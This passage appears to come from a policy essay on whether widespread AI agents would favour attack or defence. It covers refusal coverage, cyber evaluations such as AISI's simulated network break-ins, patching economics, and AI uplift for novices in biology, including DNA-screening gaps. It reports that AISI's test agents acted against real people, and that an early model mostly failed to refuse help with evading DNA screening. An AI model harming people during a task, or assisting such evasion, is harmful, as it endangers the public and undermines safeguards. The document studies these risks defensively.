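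Righetti's estimates reflect this link between ability and intention. He assumes that if AI could coach people through the laboratory work and planning, the share of less-trained people who attempt an attack would double. Together with their greater skill, this would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent (with a 90 percent range of 0.15 to 13 percent). Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 percent. These are informed guesses about AI much weaker than a delegate, but they show that even people who expect very few attackers can expect the risk to grow severalfold.

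Until now, lack of skill only had to stop the few people who tried to cause serious harm. Delegates would supply that skill, so preventing harm would depend on nearly everyone on earth being unwilling to try, even during a personal crisis.

### Delegates that refuse

A natural reply is that delegates should refuse such orders. Felix's proposal for a monopoly includes a refusal to make weapons, and the same feature could go into everybody's delegate, which would then serve its principal only within limits. Refusal has a large advantage over punishment because it doesn't depend on fear. It could stop someone who is willing to die, or a careless principal who wants to skip the safety test.

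How much this helps depends on how many delegates refuse. If 99.9 percent do, and principals get their delegates at random, only about 8 of the 8,000 undeterrable people would have one that would help them. Bostrom estimates that halving this group might remove 5 or 10 percent of the risk. A thousandfold cut is about ten halvings, so his estimate implies that it would remove at least half.

Incomplete refusal is a weak safeguard against malicious principals because they wouldn't accept a delegate at random. With 99.9 percent coverage, the remaining 0.1 percent amounts to 8 million delegates, and 8,000 determined people could go looking for them. Careless people have no such reason to search, so the same coverage could cut their accidents about a thousandfold, from 0.8 a year to one every 1,250 years, if refusals were reliable.

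Unrestricted delegates would also appeal to people who mean no harm. A researcher might be tired of explaining that she is working on a vaccine, and a frightened principal might want a delegate without limits because her neighbor could have one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes a similar problem with imaginary glasses that see through walls and clothing. Everyone might prefer a world without them, but each person gains by having a pair, so voluntary restraint breaks down. According to the essay, dangerous misuse of AI will probably be rare, but a small minority could still determine the rules for everyone, much as a few people's peanut allergies keep peanuts out of many shared spaces.

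Other delegates could boycott any delegate that had no limits, but a boycott would not stop a principal who already had what she needed. To stop her, somebody would have to test every new delegate, prevent people from removing its limits or training their own delegates without limits, and shut down any such delegates that still appeared.

A central enforcer would still have to do this, but doing so could be less intrusive than watching every principal. Inspectors could focus on the companies and data centers that make and run delegates, at least while training a delegate takes too much computing power to hide. But whoever writes the list of forbidden orders could also use it to stop delegates from helping the political opposition.

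## What it means for a technology to favor attack

Malicious and careless principals would do much less harm if other people's delegates could protect against whatever they tried. Whether that is possible depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel each dollar an attacker spends. If guarding against a $1,000 attack costs $1 million, the defender spends $1,000 for each of the attacker's dollars, and the technology is offense-dominant. But people also use "offense-defense balance" to mean other things, and a weapon can favor attack in one sense and defense in another.

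### Cost, conquest, destruction and the first move

The earliest writers on the subject asked how easily one state could defeat another's army and take its land. Later writers applied the idea to other kinds of conflict and broadened its meaning. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists meanings that involve spending, damage, the power to coerce and even inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that a single definition covering all of these would be feasible or useful.

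Four senses of "favoring attack" matter most for delegates. Suppose a principal has a contagious germ that kills a third of the people who catch it, and nobody has a vaccine.

| Sense | Question | Answer for the germ |
|---|---|---|
| Relative cost | Is attack cheaper than protection? | Yes, if she can make it for a few thousand dollars |
| Ease of conquest | Can she use it to take and keep what others have? | No |
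| Ease of destruction | Can she use it to ruin others? | Yes |
| Advantage of moving first | Does she gain by attacking before others do? | Only if she can protect herself |

The germ can't hold a town, and it would infect an occupying army along with the inhabitants. It might make conquest harder, because an invader would hesitate to enter a country whose people could release it. Someone who looked only at conquest could therefore class the germ as a defensive weapon, although it could ruin any society it reached. Hirshleifer's decisiveness parameter doesn't measure that destruction either.

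The same distinction limits a surprising argument that very easy attack is not the worst case. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate one, because they must then arm heavily to deter each other, and the wars that break out are large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be quick and to do little damage. This offers some reassurance about conquest, since a quick victory can leave most of the loser's people and property intact, but none about the germ, which does its damage by spreading easily.

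Robert Jervis, the political scientist who began the modern debate in 1978, counted the advantage of moving first as part of the balance between attack and defense. Most later writers keep it separate, because a technology can favor attack without rewarding the side that moves first. A nuclear missile costs much less than a reliable defense against it, but a country gains little by launching first if the other side's submarines will launch in return.

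### A ratio of costs

Glaser and Kaufmann give the best-known definition in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998). They divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million in forces to overcome $1 million in defending forces, the ratio is 3 to 1. A lower ratio means an easier attack. For delegates, the attacker's aim could be something other than taking territory, such as killing a certain number of people.

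Critics object that nobody can measure this ratio separately from skill and strategy. In 1940, France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, but Germany massed its tanks, sent them through a weakly held sector and won in six weeks. The result could mean that tanks favored attack or that the Germans used them better. Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) argues that how armies use their forces has generally mattered more than their weapons.

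Glaser and Kaufmann reply that analysts should assume both sides choose the best strategies available to them. This makes the ratio well defined, but calculating it requires knowing those strategies. Before the First World War, Europe's generals failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire favored defense. Even the spending can be hard to establish. Lohn reports that cost estimates for offensive cyber operations vary by a factor of a million. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) still treats it as an open question whether a meaningful balance exists.

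Superintelligent delegates would weaken part of this objection. If every delegate planned almost perfectly, few outcomes would depend on differences in skill, and more would depend on the technology. But people deciding in advance whether they need an enforcer would have to guess at strategies no human has thought of.

### Why spending more can change the balance

A single ratio also assumes that the scale of spending doesn't matter. If $3 million always overcomes $1 million, then $6 million should overcome $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this often fails. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, so extending it along the whole border much more than doubles its value. If both sides double their budgets, the defender may therefore benefit more.

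A simple model of an invasion shows how equal growth in both armies can help the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for 10,000 soldiers per side. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads out evenly, while the attacker fills as many crossings as it can. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it meets. If both armies have 10,000 soldiers, the attacker sends them all to one crossing, meets 1,000 defenders, loses 2,000 soldiers and gets 8,000 through. With 20,000 on each side, 12,000 get through. With 40,000, the number falls to 8,000. With 50,000, nobody gets through, because the defender has 5,000 soldiers at every crossing, enough to stop the 10,000 attackers who fit there.

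Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each look for them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If each side independently finds a share *p* of the flaws, the attacker will have, on average, 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws it can use.

| Share each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one it can use |
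|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 25 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | About 1 | 100 |

At first, extra searching helps the attacker, because two people who each know a few flaws rarely know the same ones. After the halfway point it helps the defender, because fewer flaws remain that the defender hasn't found. The last column shows how much searching the attacker must do to expect a usable flaw. When the defender has found 50 flaws, the attacker needs to find 2, so each flaw the attacker finds offsets 25 of the defender's. When the defender has found 99, the attacker needs to find all 100.

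This helps settle an argument among security researchers. Eric Rescorla claimed that defenders achieve little by hunting for flaws, because attackers would seldom have found the same ones. His claim holds in the top row of the table, where the defender has fixed only 1 of the attacker's 10 flaws, but at 90 percent the defender has fixed 81 of the attacker's 90.

Even the bottom row is less safe than it looks if one flaw is enough to do serious harm. An attacker who has about one usable flaw on average has a 63 percent chance of having at least one. Both sides would have to find 99.9 percent of the flaws to bring that chance below 10 percent.

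A society of delegates would also have many attackers and many defenders. If enough attackers search independently, some attacker will find nearly every flaw that the defenders miss. Defenders also gain from numbers, provided they share what they find. Fifty defenders who each find a random tenth of the flaws will together miss only about 1 in 200. But a delegate won't share a flaw that its principal wants to keep as a weapon.

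### What has to hold

Defense catches up in the software example because the number of flaws is finite and nobody adds new ones. If programmers write new flaws faster than defenders find the old ones, the share found may never get near 99 percent. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools would decisively favor defense only if they could find a large majority of flaws and find them faster than new ones appear.

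Defenders must also fix the flaws they find, and users must install the fixes. If each side finds 99 of 100 flaws, roughly 98 of them are known to both. But if half the world's users ignore the updates, an attacker can use all 99 flaws it found against that half.

The example assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, which is probably too pessimistic. Delegates from the same company would tend to notice the same flaws, and every overlap helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the general pattern still holds when they allow for such overlaps or for diminishing returns from searching.

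The pattern is likely to appear elsewhere if a defender can stop an attack at any point it fully covers and has the resources to cover every point. Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 90 percent of the time, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. Ten missiles produce 1 expected hit, and a thousand produce 100. To hold the expected number at 1, the ship needs one interceptor per missile against 10 missiles, two per missile against 100, and three per missile against 1,000. The defender's position therefore gets worse as both sides spend more, and it can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would obstruct and hit one another.

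Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure about swarms of armed drones. Defensive drones might be able to close every gap, because they can hover around a target, coordinate their movements and attack several intruders in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave germs to future work. Whether germs favor attack may depend on what the defender tries to cover. There are far too many possible germs to prepare a vaccine against each, but germs have only a few routes into the body, and clean air would block one of the most important routes for all of them.

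### Superintelligence on both sides

Superintelligent delegates could search for flaws so thoroughly that both sides reached the bottom of the table. They might not even need to find flaws one at a time, because programmers can mathematically prove some software secure. Lohn points out that even a superintelligence could break such software only by attacking the assumptions behind the proof, for example by tampering with the hardware. That leaves the defender with less to guard. Most encryption in use today has no such proof. Experts only believe that it is hard to break, and a superintelligence might prove them wrong.

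Software could still go through a dangerous period on the way there. If people start by finding 10 percent of the flaws and delegates eventually find 99 percent, both sides have to pass through the rates in the middle of the table, where attackers do best. This period might do little damage if it is short, especially if defenders get the better tools first.

Defenders can't count on having better tools than attackers once everyone has an equal delegate. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expect leading AI companies to be able to use their stronger models to protect people from weaker ones, but they expect this advantage to shrink in fields where better models no longer improve performance. The outcome then depends on whether the technology itself favors attack. A society of equal delegates would be in this position from the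 start, although the defenders might together have more computing power than the attackers.

Pilz and colleagues suspect that biotechnology may favor attack even when the defender has the better model. For instance, a system that is very good at predicting protein shapes may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker system. The worry is unproven but plausible, because doctors can't redesign people's bodies to remove a weakness the way programmers can rewrite software.

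Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that one AI system can favor attack in one field and defense in another. They think attack often has a natural advantage because it takes less coordination. Delegates could remove much of that advantage by agreeing on a joint defense in seconds, but if the defense required eight billion air filters, making and delivering them would still take time.

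Delegates would also invent new kinds of weapons. Each new kind could favor attack at first, while defenders knew little about it, even if defense already had the advantage in every older field. Superintelligence might therefore make each established technology safer while regularly creating dangerous new ones.

### Why the worst field matters most

Attackers can choose their method. Suppose there are ten ways to cause a catastrophe, nine of which succeed once in a million attempts and one of which succeeds once in a thousand. The average success rate is about 1 in 10,000. At 200 attempts a year, as in one of the earlier estimates for undeterrable people, attackers who picked a method at random would have about a 2 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe each year. If they all picked the best method, the chance would be 18 percent, and making the other nine impossible wouldn't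 lower it.

Real attackers don't always know which method is best, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures with botulinum toxin and anthrax showed. A delegate could tell its principal which weapon to use before she wasted any money on the others.

The case for a central enforcer therefore depends on the worst field, not the average one. This is why Felix needed only one weapon without a defense to argue for a monopoly. The worst field is the one where a cheap attack could do damage from which society might not recover. Cheap attacks alone don't make a field dangerous in this way. Sending a million junk emails costs almost nothing and filtering them costs more, but society doesn't need a central enforcer to survive spam.

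If technology favors attack in a single field, that supports an enforcer for that field only, and only if the enforcer can stop attacks that the victims can't. Even if nobody can cure the disease a germ causes, an enforcer may still be able to intercept the germ easily if making it takes a rare ingredient or a large laboratory. If making it takes only common supplies and a spare room, the enforcer has to search every spare room, and the drawbacks of those searches have to be weighed against the protection they provide.

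## Cyberattack when everyone has a capable agent

Defenders have better prospects in software than in most fields, because a good patch is easy to copy and can protect every computer that runs the same program. Zuckerberg relies on this in his essay for Meta. He writes that if only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, that person could probably break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, all systems would become safer than they are today because the superintelligence would harden and update them.

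For that to happen, people or their delegates must find each flaw, report it to whoever maintains the software, write a fix, and install the fix on every computer that needs it. The first three steps do little for people who never install the fix, so Zuckerberg's argument depends on how much delegates would improve the weakest step.

### How well AI models attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the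 next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much better protected network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

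| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

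The test conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no human or AI security team was responding to the attack, and that the network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The danger has also extended beyond simulations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its own test agents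 acted against real people, in one of several such incidents across the sector.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and these two models can already do nearly all of them. A separate study by Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

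These abilities spread quickly. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and AISI found that those released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber ability. It has since found a narrower gap. A company that restricts its best model may therefore give defenders a head start of only a few months.

In all these tests, the attacker had a capable AI model and the defender didn't, so they are good evidence for the first half of Zuckerberg's claim, that a lone owner of a cybersecurity superintelligence would endanger everyone. To test the second half, AISI would have to give the defender the same model first, along with time to fix the weaknesses it found. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a company could afford to have the model attack its own network dozens of times before a criminal did.

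### Finding and repairing flaws

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives examples of AI helping defenders. Google used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and developers fixed it before releasing the new code. Google and Meta have used language models to write fixes for flaws found by automated testing. These are real successes, but both companies already spend heavily on security.

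Writing repairs faster may not help most organizations much now, but it could matter more if thousands of capable agents are looking for flaws. Google's security research team, Project Zero, gives software makers 90 days, with a possible extension, before it publishes a serious flaw, and it says they fix 96.9 percent of such flaws in time. Murphy and Stone conclude that slow repair isn't what leaves most systems exposed, which was reasonable when an attacker was unlikely to find the same flaw within 90 days.

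Defenders could also remove many flaws at once by rewriting old programs in newer languages. Languages such as C let a program read or change memory it shouldn't touch, which leads to many severe flaws. Newer languages prevent most of these mistakes automatically, and some researchers want AI to translate the old code. In 2025, models were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. They have improved a great deal since, so this may be less of an obstacle now. Murphy and Stone expect AI review of new code to favor defenders eventually, but reviewing new code doesn't fix flaws in the code already in use.

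Zuckerberg says widely available AI will definitely make systems safer once most of the world's code is "verifiably secure". This requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. A hospital might, for instance, want proof that its software never shows one patient's records to another patient.

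Such a proof wouldn't stop an employee from giving a password to an impostor, and it might prove the wrong thing if the hospital forgot to specify who counts as a doctor. Murphy and Stone point out that many successful attacks exploit human failures like these rather than brilliant technical discoveries. They think that some well-equipped companies may be able to verify all their software, but that most companies are nowhere near doing so.

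### Getting people to report flaws

Someone who finds a software flaw may prefer to keep it secret. The US National Security Agency knew about a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and told Microsoft only after hackers had obtained the agency's method of exploiting it. Two months after Microsoft released a fix, the 2017 WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock the files on hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix. The attack caused more than $4 billion in losses, about 16,000 times the roughly $250,000 the attackers collected in ransom.

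The NSA's behavior illustrates a risk of central enforcers. An authority that breaks into computers to watch or stop people has a reason to keep security flaws secret, which leaves everyone else open to attacks that use them.

If everyone had a capable agent, software flaws would be harder to keep secret, because many agents searching independently would together miss very few. Zuckerberg similarly argues that open-source software is more secure because more people can look for its flaws.

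This works only if someone checks the code and the checkers don't all miss the same flaws. Murphy and Stone note that a handful of volunteers often maintain software that runs on millions of systems, so an attacker with a large budget might understand the code better than they do. Delegates could do much of the checking that now goes undone, but those that run on the same model may miss the same flaws.

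*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by the Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026), shows that shared blind spots limit the benefit of using more AI systems to monitor a network. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.2, combining the readings of a million monitors is only about as good as combining those of five independent ones. A society that relied on many delegates to find flaws would need them to run on different models.

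### Installing the fixes

Publishing a fix also reveals that older versions have a flaw, which starts a race between users installing the fix and attackers exploiting the flaw. Suppose half of the computers that still need a fix get it each week. If attackers take one day to work out how to exploit the flaw, about 91 percent of the computers are still exposed when they begin, compared with about 0.3 percent if they take 60 days. AI has already shortened the time attackers need. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that one of its two authors exploited several serious published flaws within hours with help from Claude Sonnet 3.5, a far weaker model than those of 2026.

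Defenders can fix flaws before attackers exploit them if they speed up as much as the attackers do. If half the remaining unpatched computers got the fix every hour, about one computer in 17 million would still be exposed after a day. Haigh now advises British organizations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days".

Most UK businesses are slow to adopt basic security measures. According to government figures that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 percent had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19 percent had given any staff security training in the past year. Murphy and Stone call businesses like these "trailing-edge organizations", which employ too few security staff, depend on old software and put off improvements until they are attacked.

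Large companies can be trailing-edge too. The credit agency Equifax used a program whose makers announced a serious flaw on March 6, 2017. The US government alerted Equifax, whose staff updated their systems within days but overlooked one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and eventually took records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to automate its updates and keep an accurate list of its software, but it hadn't finished doing either.

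Personal delegates would help most in defending against cyberattacks, and this is the best argument for Zuckerberg's claim. A delegate wouldn't forget to update a server. It could check every program its principal used, and test and install a new fix overnight. A dentist's office would have as good a security engineer as a bank, and the shortage of trained people would no longer matter.

Some delays in fixing flaws would remain. In 2014, makers of web servers quickly fixed a flaw called Heartbleed, but the flawed software also ran inside industrial controllers and other equipment. Owners had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to test and release an update, and some manufacturers had gone out of business. A superintelligent delegate might write the missing update itself, if the machine accepted it. An owner may also refuse to stop a production line for an update, and a faithful delegate would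 respect that decision.

Small organizations have often escaped attack because they weren't worth a skilled criminal's time, but that protection is disappearing. If an attempt costs $168, an attacker breaks even when the victim has a one in five chance of paying $840. Zero Energy's $168 price won't apply exactly to real networks, but prices anywhere near it would make very small businesses worth attacking.

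### Why separate defenders spend too little

An owner who puts off an update doesn't bear all the consequences. The 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline company led to panic buying of gasoline across the American South, and WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Nagaraj and Lee model this problem with a network of firms in which a break-in at one can spread to the others. Each firm decides what share of its own weakness to remove, and each improvement costs more than the last. If an isolated firm would remove a share *b*, then

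a connected firm's own choice = *b* × *M*
the best choice for all firms together = *b* × *z*

*M* includes the firm's own risk plus whatever spreads to others and comes back to it. The larger *z* also includes the harm that stays with the others. The table applies the formulas to three small networks, with *b* at 30 percent. In the two connected networks, each firm directly passes on half as much risk as it starts with, divided equally among its neighbors.

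| Network | What each firm removes | What would be best for all |
|---|---|---|
| One isolated firm | 30% | 30% |
| Two connected firms | 40% | 60% |
| Eleven firms, all connected | 31% | 60% |

When a firm has more neighbors, less of the danger it creates comes back to it, so it behaves almost as if it were alone. A person with a delegate would be one of billions. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of 200 firms, a compulsory minimum for each firm reduced expected harm by 39.1 percent. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

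Nagaraj and Lee argue that only cutting the connections or imposing a minimum level of protection closes the gap. Meeting to coordinate wouldn't be enough, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. But their model doesn't include contracts. In the two-firm example, raising protection from 40 to 60 percent would save each firm 20 percent more than it costs, provided both did it. Krier's bargaining agents could agree on this in seconds. Each firm would still gain a little by secretly breaking the agreement, so the firms would also need inspections and a penalty.

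Disconnection could be that penalty. It would work better than a boycott of someone making a germ, because an insecure computer can harm other computers only while it can reach them. Delegates could demand proof of recent updates before exchanging any data, and disconnect from anyone who refused. They would also have to check their partners' partners, since an infection can arrive through a secure company that deals with an insecure one.

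Disconnection works badly against a supplier that everybody needs. Such a supplier is also the most tempting target, because the damage from a break-in grows with the number of customers, while the cost of the attack may not. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's numerical examples, an attacker who wants money prefers to attack the shared supplier once 36 firms depend on it, and an attacker who mainly wants to cause harm prefers to do so once 5 firms depend on it. If billions of delegates ran on a few companies' models, those companies would be the most attractive targets in the world, and few principals would be able to disconnect from them.

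### What would still need an authority

Delegates could find software flaws, write fixes and install most updates without anyone in charge. They could also agree on technical standards, as engineers often do now. An authority becomes necessary when someone ignores the standards and others can't protect themselves by disconnecting.

Murphy and Stone want governments to set a legal minimum for security and let people sue companies that lose their data by falling below it. They also propose paying for inspections of small businesses. Lawsuits would make careless companies pay for more of the harm they cause, but probably not all of it. Equifax's payout of at least $380 million came to about $2.60 for each person whose records it lost. A company may also be unable to pay for the damage it causes, so governments would also need rules that apply before an attack.

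Disclosure needs less central control. Anyone who finds a flaw can set a deadline for fixing it and publish it after the deadline, as Project Zero does, without anyone's permission. A law could require companies and government agencies to report the flaws they find, and the NSA's history of keeping flaws secret is a good reason to include agencies. Such a law would do little to make criminals report flaws, since nobody can easily tell what a private delegate has discovered. Independent searchers who find and report the same flaws are a better defense against criminals.

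Compulsory updates are most needed for hospitals, power grids and the suppliers that everyone depends on. Haigh advises organizations to take old systems offline if they can't monitor or repair them, but he can't make a private company do so. An authority with that power would still be much less intrusive than one that hunts for secret weapons, because it could check which software a machine was running without learning what its owner's delegate was working on. It also wouldn't have to prevent every break-in, since victims can recover from most of them and improve their defenses.

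Zuckerberg proposes giving the government early versions of new models so that its engineers can find and patch flaws before attackers have the same tools. He also wants AI companies to commit technical staff to protecting critical infrastructure. His plan therefore relies on the government having better tools than everyone else until every system is secure.

The power to force updates would need limits. Anyone who could install software on every computer in the world could take control of all of them, and an attacker who captured the update system could do the same. A safer system would let the authority order an update but have each owner's delegate inspect the code before installing it. An owner whose delegate objected could keep the machine offline until someone settled the dispute.

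## Engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons

Engineered pathogens are the strongest case for a central enforcer. Nobody can protect eight billion people overnight the way a software company can patch every computer, and a single release of a contagious germ could reach most people. Drones have made attacks much cheaper, but Ukraine shoots down most of those Russia sends, often with other drones.

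### Why a contagious germ favors attack

Unlike a bomb, which does its damage once, a pathogen makes copies of itself in everyone it infects, so an attacker has to cause only the first infections. Suppose each infected person infects three others about five days later. The table starts from a single case and compares an unchecked outbreak with one in which a measure blocks half of transmissions.

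| Day | New infections, nothing blocked | New infections, half of transmissions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 243 | 8 |
| 50 | 59,000 | 58 |
| 75 | 14 million | 440 |
| 100 | 3.5 billion | 3,300 |

Real outbreaks slow down before they reach billions, because people avoid each other and survivors become immune. A government that notices the outbreak on day 75 instead of day 50 faces about 240 times as many new infections. Partial protection helps far more against an outbreak than against missiles. A shield that stops half the missiles leaves half the damage, whereas blocking half of the transmissions cuts new infections on day 100 by a factor of a million. Halving transmissions again would end the outbreak, because each person would then infect fewer than one other on average.

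A field can be extremely offense-dominant and still have a defense that people can afford. If a germ cost $10,000 to make and defenders bought everyone on earth a $50 respirator, they would spend $40 million for each of the attacker's dollars. The total of $400 billion would still be less than half a percent of what the world produces in a year, and the respirators would also work against the next airborne germ.

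Attackers with a recipe also need the organism or its genetic material, a suitable laboratory, and enough practical skill to keep the organism alive and notice when something has gone wrong. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but failed at this stage. How much these obstacles still protect against attacks depends on how well AI can help a beginner overcome them.

### Novices in the laboratory

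The best evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. (They used a harmless virus.)

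Four people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

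The trial probably rules out a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 percent of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The organizers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

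Language models help much more with written problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in use during the laboratory trial, had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts at troubleshooting in their own specialties.

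Researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the trial's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This suggests that the gap wasn't only due to a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, which is a common explanation, although participants did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial is therefore less reassuring about the future, because wrong advice will become rarer as models improve.

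### Where developers put their models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models* explains that a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. A month earlier, it had found the same judgment much less clear for Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers if someone removed its safeguards. A superintelligent personal delegate would pass both thresholds by definition.

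OpenAI rates its models High in biology, one level below Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI offers only to organizations it has approved. It is the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra with looser limits, and it refused 9 percent of the questions on a test of hazardous knowledge, compared with 29 percent for Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also describes one model released in two forms with different safeguards. Both versions therefore contain the dangerous knowledge, and what a user can get depends on limits the company sets.

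Those limits can fail by accident. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of OpenAI's newer flagship, tested with its external filters off, refused only 2 percent of requests for help in evading DNA screening. Earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI fixed this after SecureBio reported it. The model scored about 61 percent on virology questions, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6 percent, but SecureBio saw no sudden jump in biological ability over earlier models.

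### Screening orders for DNA

Defenses against a germ differ in how many people have to cooperate.

| Defense | What one person can do alone | Who else has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Nothing | Nearly every supplier in the world |
| Early detection by sequencing | Very little | Enough cities and airports to notice an outbreak, and governments that act on the warning |
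| Respirators | Buy one and wear it | Nobody |
| Air filters and far-ultraviolet light | Protect her own home | The owners of shared buildings |
| Vaccines | Get vaccinated once one exists | Developers, factories and regulators |

Most of these defenses work even with some holdouts. In the earlier example, the outbreak shrinks once people block more than two-thirds of transmissions. Screening is much more vulnerable to holdouts, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

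Companies that make DNA to order can check each customer and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that on November 5, 2026, the US government began requiring researchers it funds to buy from approved suppliers that do both, and that the rules take effect in stages over 340 days. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but noted that it doesn't cover researchers without federal money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it leaves out DNA-making machines already in use, and that people can alter a germ without ordering DNA.

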